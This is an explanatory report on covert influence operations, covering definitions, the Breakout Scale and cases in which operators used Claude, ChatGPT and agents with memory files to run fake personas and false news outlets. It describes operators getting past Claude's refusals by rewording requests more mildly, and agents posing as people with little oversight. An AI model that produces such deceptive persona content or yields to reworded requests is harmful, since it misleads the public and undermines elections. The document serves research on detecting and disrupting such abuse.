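# Covert influence operations run with AI, and what AI providers' usage rules can do about them

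## What counts as a covert influence operation

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to shift public opinion or a political outcome while hiding who runs it or why. The people behind it may work for a government, a party, a company or a marketing agency, and their audience may be at home or abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which describes five such operations among the company's own users, defines them in nearly the same way, as attempts to manipulate opinion or influence politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them".

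The main test of a covert influence operation is whether it hides who is behind it. Election campaigns, charities, lobbyists and advertisers all make organised efforts to shift opinion, and few people object as long as they can see who is talking. Facebook's *Threat Report* (2021) defined the wider class, influence operations, as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal", which depends heavily on what counts as corrupting a debate. Concealment is easier to check. An operation can be covert even if everything it posts is true.

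### Sockpuppets, astroturfing and hidden sponsors

A sockpuppet is an account that someone runs under an invented identity while hiding their own. The persona is that invented identity, including its name, picture, biography, opinions and writing style. The best-known sockpuppets belonged to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a "troll farm" in Saint Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media around the 2016 US presidential election. The agency used Facebook, Google, Twitter, Reddit and Medium, among other services, according to *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021). In January 2018 Twitter said it had notified about 1.4 million people who might have engaged with the agency's accounts.

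Astroturfing makes an organised or paid campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. It can be done on a large scale without a language model. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign supporting repeal that produced about 8.5 million comments, many in the names of real people without their consent. One college student who opposed repeal had submitted more than seven million under made-up names.

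A message has undisclosed sponsorship when its audience is not told that someone paid for or directed it. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown Linked to U.S. Political Consultancy* describes how Facebook traced a set of fake accounts, some with computer-generated faces, to a consultancy called Rally Forge. The accounts had left thousands of comments on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, and the firm's clients included a pro-hunting organisation, the Inclusive Conservation Group. To readers, the comments looked like hunters' own opinions, with no sign of a client. The case also involved astroturfing and sockpuppets, and operations usually combine these forms. Covert campaigning sold as a commercial service is called influence-for-hire. Stanford Internet Observatory notes that it appeals to clients partly because they can plausibly deny involvement if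 the work comes to light.

### Actors, behaviour and content

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) separates three complaints that public argument about online deception tends to mix together: that the Russians are doing it, that the accounts are fake, and that the posts are lies. Camille François wrote the paper for a working group on content moderation while working at Graphika, a company that investigates online networks.

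Actors are the people who knowingly run a campaign while concealing their identity and intent. Finding them is similar to tracking hackers. Behaviour covers the techniques, from automated accounts to paid engagement, that make a few people look like many. Content means the posts themselves. Any user can read a post and judge it, but hardly anyone outside a platform can trace an operator or see patterns across thousands of accounts. François suspects that this is why regulators have concentrated on content. Regulating content is also most likely to conflict with free expression, since human rights law protects much of the speech that regulators would like to call harmful.

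An operation's false content, coordinated behavior and actor can be identified at different times, as a 2014 hoax by the Internet Research Agency (IRA) shows. On 11 September 2014, Twitter accounts began spreading reports of a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. The hoax also used videos, a dedicated website and alarming messages to officials and journalists. Officials soon established that the accident had not happened, but only later did it become clear that the accounts had worked together to imitate a spreading local panic. Platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm who was responsible.

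A company may cite only one of the three headings when it removes a network that is objectionable under all of them. In March 2019 Facebook took down 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines, saying the operators had coordinated and used fake accounts. Later analysis also found hate speech in the material and photographs doctored to show politicians in wheelchairs.

The division carries over to AI. A company that offers a language model can see what a user asks it to write, but OpenAI acknowledges that it does not always know how the output is distributed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch, with much the same content, drew almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were already more popular than others.

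### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Facebook eventually based its rule against these operations on behaviour. François and douek write that before the 2016 election, platforms generally had no clear policy on such operations and no team in charge of the issue. When Facebook removed a batch of IRA accounts in April 2018, it gave only an actor-based reason, that the IRA controlled them.

That reason is available only to a company that can say who the actor is. On 31 July 2018 Facebook (2018) announced that it had removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts for breaking its "ban on coordinated inauthentic behavior", the first public use of the phrase. In a companion post, Facebook (2018) had its chief security officer, Alex Stamos, explain that the company was acting without attributing the accounts to any particular group or country. A rule about conduct made that possible.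 (The company had thought of "coordinated inauthentic activity", François and douek report, but did not care for the acronym.)

The definition has since changed several times. Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy gave the first public explanation in a video (Gleicher, 2018). Facebook's parent company, Meta, records the later wordings in the change log under its current policy page, *Inauthentic Behavior*. In these texts, "assets" means accounts, Pages, groups and the like.

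| Version | What counts as coordinated inauthentic behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| December 2018 | Pages or people who work together to mislead others about their identity or their activities |
| By 2020 | Several assets acting in concert to mislead people or Facebook, with fake accounts central to the operation |
| A later revision | Sophisticated deception with inauthentic accounts at its centre, by operators who evade detection or pass as authentic, use varied techniques for strategic ends, and mainly seek to manipulate public debate |
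| Since December 2025 | Especially sophisticated deception with false identities at its centre, by operators who use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) presented the latest rewrite as a simplification and a way to spare genuine communities that an operation had targeted or taken over. The rewrite also dropped the condition about public debate, so a network can now qualify whatever its aim. The general rule for users used to forbid deceiving people about the popularity of content and about who owns or controls a Page, but it now mentions only identity and origin. The omission of popularity is odd because astroturfing consists of faking it, and Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* rule for advertisers still covers popularity and purpose. Most astroturfing networks would probably violate the identity clause anyway.

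The claim to ignore content has stayed constant. Gleicher (2019) explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what these campaigns post "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political speech if it came from the people it seemed to come from. A test for truth would therefore miss most of the activity and catch sincere users who were wrong. Kalenský, in *What more could we want from social media platforms*, adds a more self-interested reason, which is that focusing on deceptive conduct lets companies dismiss the accusation that they act as a "Ministry of Truth". Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) takes the same approach, basing enforcement on deception and coordination regardless of the narrative or whether the operation is foreign or domestic.

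Meta does not quite meet this standard. Its 2019 rules reserved the broadest penalties for operations on behalf of foreigners or governments, so the penalties depended partly on who the actor was. Its current policy, which Meta describes as agnostic of content, also includes a rule about content. Governments that block social media at home may not use their official departments and embassies to deny the use of force in an unlawful attack on another state. This rule applies even when an embassy posts under its own name and is not hiding its identity.

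### Hard cases

If a campaign group emails a text to its members and ten thousand of them post it on the same morning, nobody has hidden anything as long as the members are real, they post as themselves, and the group is open about its campaign. This is true even though the posts look from a distance like the work of a network of fake accounts. Fans of Korean pop music also acted together when they took up American politics in 2020. The Intercept (2020) reported that they flooded hashtags such as #WhiteLivesMatter with clips of their favourite singers until nobody could use the hashtags for anything else. That was coordinated and plainly meant to disrupt, but it involved no invented people and no secret sponsor. Fans were also among those who reserved tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stayed away. Those fans hid why they were booking, so a strict reader of the definition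 at the head of this section could count the prank as covert, though Facebook's rule would not cover it.

In September 2020 The Washington Post reported that an affiliate of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA was paying teenagers in Phoenix, Arizona, to post on social media. As CNetS's *Evidence of a coordinated network amplifying inauthentic narratives in the 2020 US* (2020) summarises, their accounts posted identical messages, including false claims about Covid-19 and electoral fraud, and both Facebook and Twitter suspended some of them. A rule against fake accounts is hard to apply to a real teenager posting from a personal account, but the hidden payment and direction still make the campaign covert in the ordinary sense. McGregor (2020), in *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?*, used the case to ask what "coordinated inauthentic behavior" covers.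 Facebook had a clearer case in October, when it removed the Rally Forge network, which used many fake accounts. The affiliate, Turning Point Action, was also a client of that firm. A year later, Robertson reported in *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms* that Facebook would extend its methods to campaigns without impersonation, provided that the real users behind them were breaking its rules together.

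Anonymous dissidents have good reason to hide who they are, and François argues that a ban on anonymity would silence vulnerable people while doing little to stop a well-funded military or intelligence service. The useful distinction is between withholding a name and supplying a false one to mislead. A teacher in an authoritarian state who blogs as "a teacher" doesn't mislead readers about what sort of person is speaking or how many there are. If the same teacher ran twenty accounts with twenty biographies, that would mislead them, however good the cause. Rules against fakery can also be used against the people they ought to protect. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI described in 2026 listed mass reporting of dissidents' accounts among their tactics, and Meta's policy separately forbids misusing its reporting system to silence others.

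Labelled state media may be propaganda, but they are not covert, because viewers can discount what a government channel says about that government. In August 2019, after Chinese state outlets had bought advertisements against the Hong Kong protests, Twitter barred state-controlled media from advertising but let them keep their ordinary accounts. François expected the company to have trouble telling state-controlled outlets from independent broadcasters funded by taxes. An outlet becomes covert when it conceals state control. A news site, think tank or institute that hides who controls it is called a front organisation. Baltnews, for example, presented itself as independent while the Kremlin ran it.

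Disclosure matters most when a company pays fans to promote it. If a drinks company pays enthusiasts to praise its new flavour and they say so, the praise is advertising. If they don't, it is undisclosed sponsorship, which many countries regulate through advertising law. Whether to call it an influence operation depends on the company's aim. Selling drinks is a commercial aim, but getting the same fans to present themselves as worried citizens opposing a sugar tax is an attempt to influence politics. Facebook's 2019 policy made a different distinction. It classed financially motivated spam and fake engagement as "inauthentic behaviour" rather than "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", and the penalties could be as mild as a warning or a lower ranking.

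### The charge that the term is vague

In a July 2020 Slate article, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek objected that deciding what is coordinated and what is inauthentic is "far from a value-free judgment call", because both are "matters of degree". Hardly anything online is wholly authentic or wholly free of attempts to manipulate the algorithm, so somebody at the company has to decide how much is too much, and people will exploit the uncertainty. *Hoodwinked* (2020), from ISD, a London think tank that studies extremism, found the policy "still somewhat cloaked in mystery" two years after its introduction.

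The year after the Slate article, François and douek added evidence that platforms apply such rules unevenly. Members of Congress used Facebook's term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as if it were a technical category. Twitter's public archive included only operations that the company could reliably tie to a state, and Google had never published a precise definition of its category. By the end of August 2021 Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit three, and the lists did not match. Google and Twitter both listed takedowns of Spamouflage, a large China-based network that independent researchers had repeatedly exposed, but Facebook left it out of its reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The American domestic campaigns that Facebook disclosed never appeared in Google's or Twitter's reports, even where journalists had confirmed that the same campaign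 ran on several platforms.

The label also affects how much the public learns. When a platform removes accounts under its influence-operation policy, it publishes a description, the number of accounts and sometimes data for researchers. If it removes the same accounts as spam, they are only counted in an aggregate figure. A platform that wants to look vigilant therefore has a reason to use the influence-operation label freely, and one that would rather avoid questions has a reason to call the accounts spam. Governments also have an interest in which operations get the label. France sent Facebook evidence of Russian campaigns in Africa while people associated with the French military were running their own covert campaign there.

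Others think the term focuses on the wrong thing. *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, a theoretical paper from 2025, argues that the term confuses inauthenticity with the intent to manipulate, and that intent should define the field. According to the research overview *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, another critic, Hurcombe, sees Meta's announcements as a way to shift blame outside the company and draw attention away from the platform's design and from partisan accounts with verified owners.

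The platforms have answers to some of these criticisms. By 2020, Facebook's rule required that fake accounts be central to an operation, which gives investigators a question of fact to start from and excludes ordinary campaigning. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020) acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour and proposed to publish examples of them. As for taking sides, Facebook removed the French network as well as Russian ones. Meta's cumulative record includes networks from 81 countries, and its latest cases come from Ukraine, Israel, France and Spain as well as Russia and Iran.

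The first answer is good but limited. It makes the rule less vague, but the rule then covers fewer cases, as the Phoenix teenagers showed. Little came of the promise about grey areas, and a year later François and douek could find no second report in the series. douek's criticism that enforcement may be selective still stands, because a long list of removals from many countries cannot settle the question when outsiders never see the cases that a company reviewed and chose not to act on.

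### The Breakout Scale

Establishing that an operation is covert does not show whether it matters. Most attempts to assess that split the question in two. Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* adds "degree" and "effect" to the categories of actors, behaviour and content. Degree is how widely the material spread and among whom. Effect is what it did to those people, which is far harder to find out.

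The usual measure of an influence operation's impact is the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. The investigator Ben Nimmo introduced it in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020). He wanted a measure that researchers could apply as soon as they found an operation, using evidence that others could check.

| Category | How far the operation has got |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | One community on one platform |
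| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it outside social media |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

If sockpuppets start a rumour that a city is about to close its hospital, the operation is in Category One while the rumour circulates in a single Facebook group of people who already distrust the mayor. It moves to Two if the same people also share the rumour on Telegram, and to Three if parents' groups and football forums on several sites pick it up. A report in the regional newspaper that repeats the rumour makes the operation Category Four, and a mayoral candidate who mentions the rumour in a speech makes it Five. The operation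 reaches Six when the council calls an emergency vote on hospital funding. The early steps depend on the rumour spreading beyond its original audience and the later ones on people with audiences of their own, which is why Nimmo stresses the need to warn journalists, politicians and celebrities that they are targets.

AI companies have adopted the scale for their own cases; OpenAI rated none of its five 2024 cases above Two. The scale is quick to use and allows comparison, but it can produce odd ratings. A call for violence puts an operation in the top category even if almost nobody saw it. Press attention raises an operation to Four when it spreads the message further, but that attention can be what the operators want. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the IRA ran a campaign that boasted of controlling the vote. The campaign seemed designed to be exposed, since news of an all-powerful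 troll farm would achieve its aim without further effort.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, accepts that the scale works for campaigns that seek to go viral but finds it limited for those that don't rely on wide exposure to succeed. The fake comments of 2017, for example, were intended for one reader, a federal agency, and didn't need to spread from one community to another.

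The Breakout Scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it changes minds. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents this as the scale's advantage, since analysts can use it without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, sets a stricter standard, under which the only rigorous test of influence is a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. By that standard, even the emergency vote on the hospital is weak evidence of influence until someone can show that the council would not have held it anyway.

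## How AI creates and runs fake accounts

Before a covert operation can spread anything, it needs accounts that pass for people. Someone has to invent a persona for each account, find a picture, write in a consistent voice for weeks, decide which posts to answer and report to whoever funds the operation. At the Internet Research Agency, human staff did all of this. Operators have since used AI to do parts of the work, first to produce pictures and text, and more recently to manage the accounts and write the software that runs them. People still choose the political line.

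### From biography to progress report

A fake account starts with a biography and a photograph. Operators used to write the biography themselves and often copied the photograph from a stranger's profile, which was risky because anyone could search for the original. Image generators can now create faces that belong to nobody, and language models can write biographies in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company behind the Claude language models, describes a commercial surveillance platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, whose makers had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts. They had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German that posed as the work of both supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. Anthropic caught this early and does not think anyone had used the accounts.

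Keeping an account's voice consistent takes more effort. Someone posing as a retired nurse from Ohio has to remember what the nurse has already said and write like an American. Agencies needed staff who knew the right languages, and each employee could keep track of only so many characters. A model removes most of the language problem. In a network that OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) traces to China, operators posing as Americans from various backgrounds wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese.

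Models can also imitate a real person's writing. People working for an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization (MEK), had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

A new account that posts only about politics looks suspicious, so careful operators first build up a history of ordinary activity. Staff used to do this by hand, posting about topics such as food or football, or operators bought accounts that already had a history. Software can now build these histories for hundreds of accounts at once.

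Many operators skip this stage. Accounts don't need much of a history to flood other people's reply threads. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) documents how the Russian state-backed operation Doppelgänger used more than 50 personas on X (formerly Twitter) in October 2026 that were about a month old and posted once each. More than 1,000 other accounts, most of which the operators had created in bulk on 5 October, then reposted the material an estimated 150,000 times in three days. By 10 October, X's suspensions had cut the visible reposts to about 38,000, and few real users had engaged with any single post.

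Comments are the easiest part to automate. Operators used to paste the same text into many accounts, which made it easy to notice. A model can write fifty versions of an opinion almost as quickly as one. An operator in Kenya asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts that would read like spontaneous public remarks. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator chose the topics, talking points and hashtags beforehand, and used the same template to advertise retail brands. Anthropic put the campaign in Category One of the Breakout Scale because it found no sign that the posts had reached real people outside the network and the local influencers who took part. OpenAI found a similar division of labour around Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, in which one user generated batches of short English comments and accounts that seemed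 to come from different parts of the world posted them.

A person or a simple script used to decide what a fake account would like, share or answer. Operators could also buy likes. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, tests the platforms by buying fake engagement for its own non-political posts, and in its sixth annual round it found such services still widely available. Unlike a bought like, a reply requires judgement, because it has to suit both the post it answers and the persona supposedly writing it. Replies were therefore labour-intensive until operators began using language models to make these decisions.

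The last step is a report to the client or boss. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to edit regular status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI says the reports described at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, so AI had joined a large workforce without replacing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, also describes internal reporting in both its cases, one Russian and one Iranian. Such documents give outsiders an unusually good inside view of an operation, but the people who write them want to impress whoever pays them, so the figures may be exaggerated.

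### The Russian bot farm of 2024

On 9 July 2024 the US government announced that it had seized two domain names and searched 968 accounts on X. The accounts belonged to a bot farm, a large set of fake profiles controlled by one piece of software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), the Russian state broadcaster RT developed the bot farm and Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. Many of the profiles supposedly belonged to Americans. X suspended the accounts that were still running.

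RT had access to software called Meliorator as early as 2022. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), issued with US, Dutch and Canadian partners, describes a control panel with a tab for "souls" and a tab for "thoughts". To create a soul, or false identity, the operator chose an archetype or a few traits, and the software filled in the remaining fields, such as location, political views and biography. Thoughts were automated actions, such as liking, sharing or commenting on a post, that the operator could assign to one soul or a group.

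Souls with a full profile, including an AI-generated photograph, did most of the posting. Others had little more than a username and were used to like existing posts. The developers built a third group's personas without AI, using data collected by a web crawler. These accounts gained followers through heavy activity and then repeated the operation's material. The FBI considered them the most convincing of the three groups.

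The Justice Department called the bot farm "AI-enhanced", which seems accurate for the photographs but overstated for some of the rest. The developers generated biographical details with Faker, a free programming library normally used to fill test databases with made-up names and addresses. Choosing an archetype and letting software fill in the details is automation, but it is much simpler than a model that can hold a conversation. Meliorator could receive and answer direct messages, but it was generally not used for this because someone would have had to respond in real time.

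### Influence as a service, 2025

Within a year, an operator had used a language model to get around that limit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook. The service used Claude to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts, based on the persona's politics and the client's aims. Claude also wrote the comments in the appropriate language, wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting pictures.

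The operator kept each persona in a structured data file, according to passages of Anthropic's fuller report quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The system tracked the persona's attributes, its past engagement and the themes it was supposed to promote. A language model does not by itself remember earlier sessions, so a record like this allows the same character to appear on two platforms with the same opinions and history. The operator also instructed the accounts to respond with humour or sarcasm when accused of being bots.

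At least four campaigns used the system. One praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others covered energy security for European readers, cultural identity for Iranians, and politicians and development projects in Kenya. Anthropic thought the content resembled what states put out but could not confirm who the clients were.

Anthropic reports that the personas "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts. That figure covers the accounts the personas approached and doesn't measure how many people replied or noticed. Nothing went viral, but the operator wasn't trying for that. The personas expressed moderate views and were meant to last a long time, so counting views on single posts would miss most of what the client had paid for. The case is good evidence that a model can do the routine work of running accounts, but Anthropic had no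 measure of whether any reader changed their mind.

### Trolling Stone, 2026

Newer operations that use AI to run accounts are not always more automated. In one that OpenAI described in February 2026, people still did most of the managing. The operation concerned Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentine authorities had arrested as an alleged cult leader. The ChatGPT users were probably in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, with further activity from Argentina and Kazakhstan, and the Pakistani part was connected to an influence-for-hire business. OpenAI called the operation Trolling Stone because some of its accounts had attacked the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had published an unflattering article about Rudnev.

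The users generated short items of general Argentine news for Facebook Pages that posed as local outlets. They also translated articles about the Rudnev case from Russian into Argentine Spanish. Other ChatGPT accounts in the network then wrote comments on the articles, which the network posted through a range of fake reader accounts on Facebook, YouTube, Medium and a news website. Most of the operation's comments replied to articles it had generated itself, so an outsider would have seen what looked like a lively argument between unconnected people.

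The attack on *Rolling Stone* was the main exception. Complaints about the magazine's journalism appeared under its Facebook and Instagram posts about music, where they made little sense. Someone replied "eh????" to one complaint under a picture of the musician Santiago Motorizado.

People in the operation also entered its working instructions into ChatGPT. A user in Pakistan asked for help carrying out orders that required 20 posts a day from every fake account and a daily progress update. One of the Russian speakers asked the model to translate another set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan. That set covered the daily volume of posts and how to make the accounts look convincing. So a human manager had set the quota, and human workers used the model to meet it. This is closer to the old troll farm than to the 2025 service, except that the workers could use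 a model for writing and translation.

The Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts usually drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI still placed the operation at the low end of Category Four because some regional news sites in Argentina had published its articles. How the articles got there is unknown. Any success the operation had seems to have come from those sites, with little help from the fake readers.

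### The platform aimed at Malaysia, 2026

The fake accounts aimed at Malaysia were part of a commercial product. Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build and run an election-manipulation platform. It linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The company sold access to clients and advertised the platform as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", but presented it to outsiders as a defence against disinformation. The company also pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

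The platform had two main parts. One was a targeting system for all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, which combined census figures, election results and millions of voter records. The operators used it to find where arguments about race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive subjects, would have the most effect. The other was a network of just over 1,000 fake accounts on X. Each account went through a warm-up period in which it behaved like a real user before the operators used it. Users of the platform could set how many artificial views a chosen target should receive through a dashboard. One request, in support of the sitting prime minister, was for a million views on his account.

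Claude chose each persona's next action in the 2025 service, but it had a different role in the Malaysian case. The operators there relied heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build the dashboards they used to run and track the network. They also used Claude to rewrite stories for a fake news site and to work on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some of these requests, and the operators then tried again in milder words.

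It is hard to say how much the accounts achieved. The dashboard for one senior official showed millions of likes and views, but those numbers came from the seller's own tools, and Anthropic could not verify them. The seller charges for views, so it has an obvious reason to show large numbers. Even if the count was accurate, artificial views don't show that anyone read the material. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because its material appeared on several platforms but showed no sign of having spread into real communities. The targeting system is more worrying than the view counts, since it would be just as useful to a client with a better way of reaching voters.

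### From single prompts to standing instructions

In the simplest use of a chatbot, an operator types a request, copies the answer and pastes it into a fake account. The next day the operator has to explain the task again, and a colleague may explain it differently. By 2026 Anthropic was finding operations that had saved their instructions in files and software, so the instructions no longer depended on who was typing.

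In the simplest version, the model receives a text file with its mission and rules in session after session. One operator, whom Anthropic links with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, kept an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. Across hundreds of sessions, a master file gave it the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The operator also managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, and an internal report called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset".

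Memory files go further, because users add to them as they learn. The MEK-linked operation that impersonated the activist worked through a shared agent named "Viktor". An agent here is a model connected to tools that let it carry out a series of steps, not only answer a question. Each of Viktor's workspaces had its own long-term memory, which the users updated with banned words, approved sources and rules for handling accounts. One user loaded the group's founding doctrine so the others could reuse it. The agent could then keep producing material without a person directing every session, although a committee and a chain of human editors still reviewed the output.

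Operators can use custom software instead of a chat window. A single operator in rural Bangladesh, working in support of the Awami League party, used a program named "fake_news_3.py" that called Claude directly. Each run produced 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The material passed through a series of cloud folders and was turned into videos, which another script scheduled on YouTube a month or more ahead. The system needed very little supervision, but it was quite rigid, because the program would make the same size of batch whether or not anybody was watching the videos.

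Operators used to keep fifty personas on message by training staff and having supervisors read their posts. With standing instructions in a shared file, the people producing content do not have to coordinate, and Anthropic notes that they need not know of one another. New workers can start at once, and one operator was preparing a course to teach the method. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and new, so they show that some operators work this way but not how many. The Kenyan operator, who had batches of 50 posts and a button to copy them all, may well be more typical.

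### The swarm forecast

Some researchers expect these pieces to come together in systems that need hardly any people. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call such a system a malicious AI swarm, which they define as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, operate with minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms.

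Schroeder and colleagues forecast that one operator could direct thousands of personas run by AI agents. The agents would adapt to their own surroundings and periodically synchronise with a central system. They would map a social network to find receptive communities, test huge numbers of small variations in wording, and spread the most successful. Because they can run continuously, they could stay in a community long enough to shift what its members regard as normal. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People take cues from what others seem to believe, so a crowd of apparently independent voices is more persuasive than one account repeating itself.

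The cases match some parts of the definition better than others.

| Part of the definition | What the cases show |
| --- | --- |
| Lasting identities and memory | Present in the 2025 service's persona files and in Viktor's memory files |
| Shared objectives with varied content | Common, but people or a file that people wrote set the objectives |
| Adaptation in real time | Partial: the 2025 personas reacted to individual posts, but there is no sign that the system revised its own tactics |
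| Minimal human oversight | Partial: the Bangladeshi program and Viktor could run without constant direction, but people designed the routine or reviewed the results |
| Work across platforms | Present in the 2025 service; Meliorator worked only on X |

The four cases differ most from the forecast in adaptation. None of them shows anything like the large-scale testing of messages that the forecast describes. The Malaysian dashboards collected the kind of engagement data that a swarm would learn from, but Anthropic describes only people using them, to run and track the accounts, and doesn't mention a model using them to change its approach.

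A follow-up paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), gives a similar definition and adds four levels that make operations easier to compare. The first is AI-assisted content production, where people use models to write and translate, and most of Trolling Stone belongs there. The second consists of coordinated personas with distinct identities that people still largely direct, as in Meliorator and the Malaysian network. At the third, agents respond to engagement and change their messages or targets with less supervision. The 2025 service comes nearest to this, because Claude chose actions post by post, though within limits the operator had set. The fourth level, in which agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals, remains speculative. Volume alone doesn't move an operation up a level, so Doppelgänger's thousand reposting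 accounts would not count as a swarm.

In October 2026 these researchers still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, judgement and credible accounts while models supply volume and translation. Nearly everything Anthropic and OpenAI have reported broadly fits that description.

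The strongest evidence for faster progress comes from outside those two companies. According to The Jerusalem Post, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used openly available AI models to run thousands of autonomous bots on social media. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the investigation, describes agents that created accounts, posted and coordinated their activity with limited human input. Since people still had some input, this need not contradict the researchers' assessment, but it would put real campaigns at or near the third level. It also exposes a weakness in the evidence from AI companies, because an operator who runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, leaves no record with its maker. The most automated campaigns may therefore be the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI are least likely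 to see.

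## False newsrooms, think tanks and journalists

Fake accounts can repeat a claim thousands of times, but readers don't know who runs them. Readers are more likely to believe the claim if it comes from a professor, a research institute or a local newspaper, because they assume that somebody has checked it and that the writer has a reputation to lose. Operators who want that trust can set up their own institution or get into a real one under a false name.

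Operators who use language models still need a credible way to reach people. In 2024 Ben Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, said that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution. KQED quotes him as saying that they still have to put the content in front of people "in a way that seems credible". Later evidence from OpenAI supports this. In October 2026 the company compared campaigns that Russian and Iranian users had described in their internal reports. Those that placed stories in established media seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

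Operators can also use a false institution to do things they can't do with an account, such as hiring staff, submitting papers in its name, or publishing a ranking that other people quote without asking who made it.

### How the source of a claim disappears

The simplest way to disguise an article from state media is to remove the outlet's name, because readers who see it can guess whose view the article reflects. Malaysia Pulse, the fake news site attached to the commercial platform aimed at Malaysia, republished articles from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the Chinese broadcaster CGTN and Russia's Sputnik without their state labels, so that they looked like independent Malaysian journalism. Anthropic found that the operators also collected genuine Malaysian news stories, had Claude rewrite each one several times, and published the results under invented bylines. Rewriting makes the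 original stories harder to find with a search, and the local news makes the foreign articles around it less conspicuous.

When several outlets repeat a story from one source, readers may well think that several newsrooms have confirmed it. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, and a network of Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated them.

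Trolling Stone, the campaign about the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev, did something similar on a smaller scale. One of its Russian-speaking users edited an article defending Rudnev, which appeared the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. OpenAI found that the network's fake commenters then linked to the article as if it refuted *Rolling Stone*.

Operators can also use the names of organizations that readers already trust. During the 2026 war between Iran, the US and Israel, an Iranian state-aligned network attributed false claims to the American research institutions CSIS, Brookings and RAND. OpenAI (2025) describes a milder version, in which the promoters of an invented news brand called Newstop Africa listed it beside legitimate outlets, probably to make it seem more credible.

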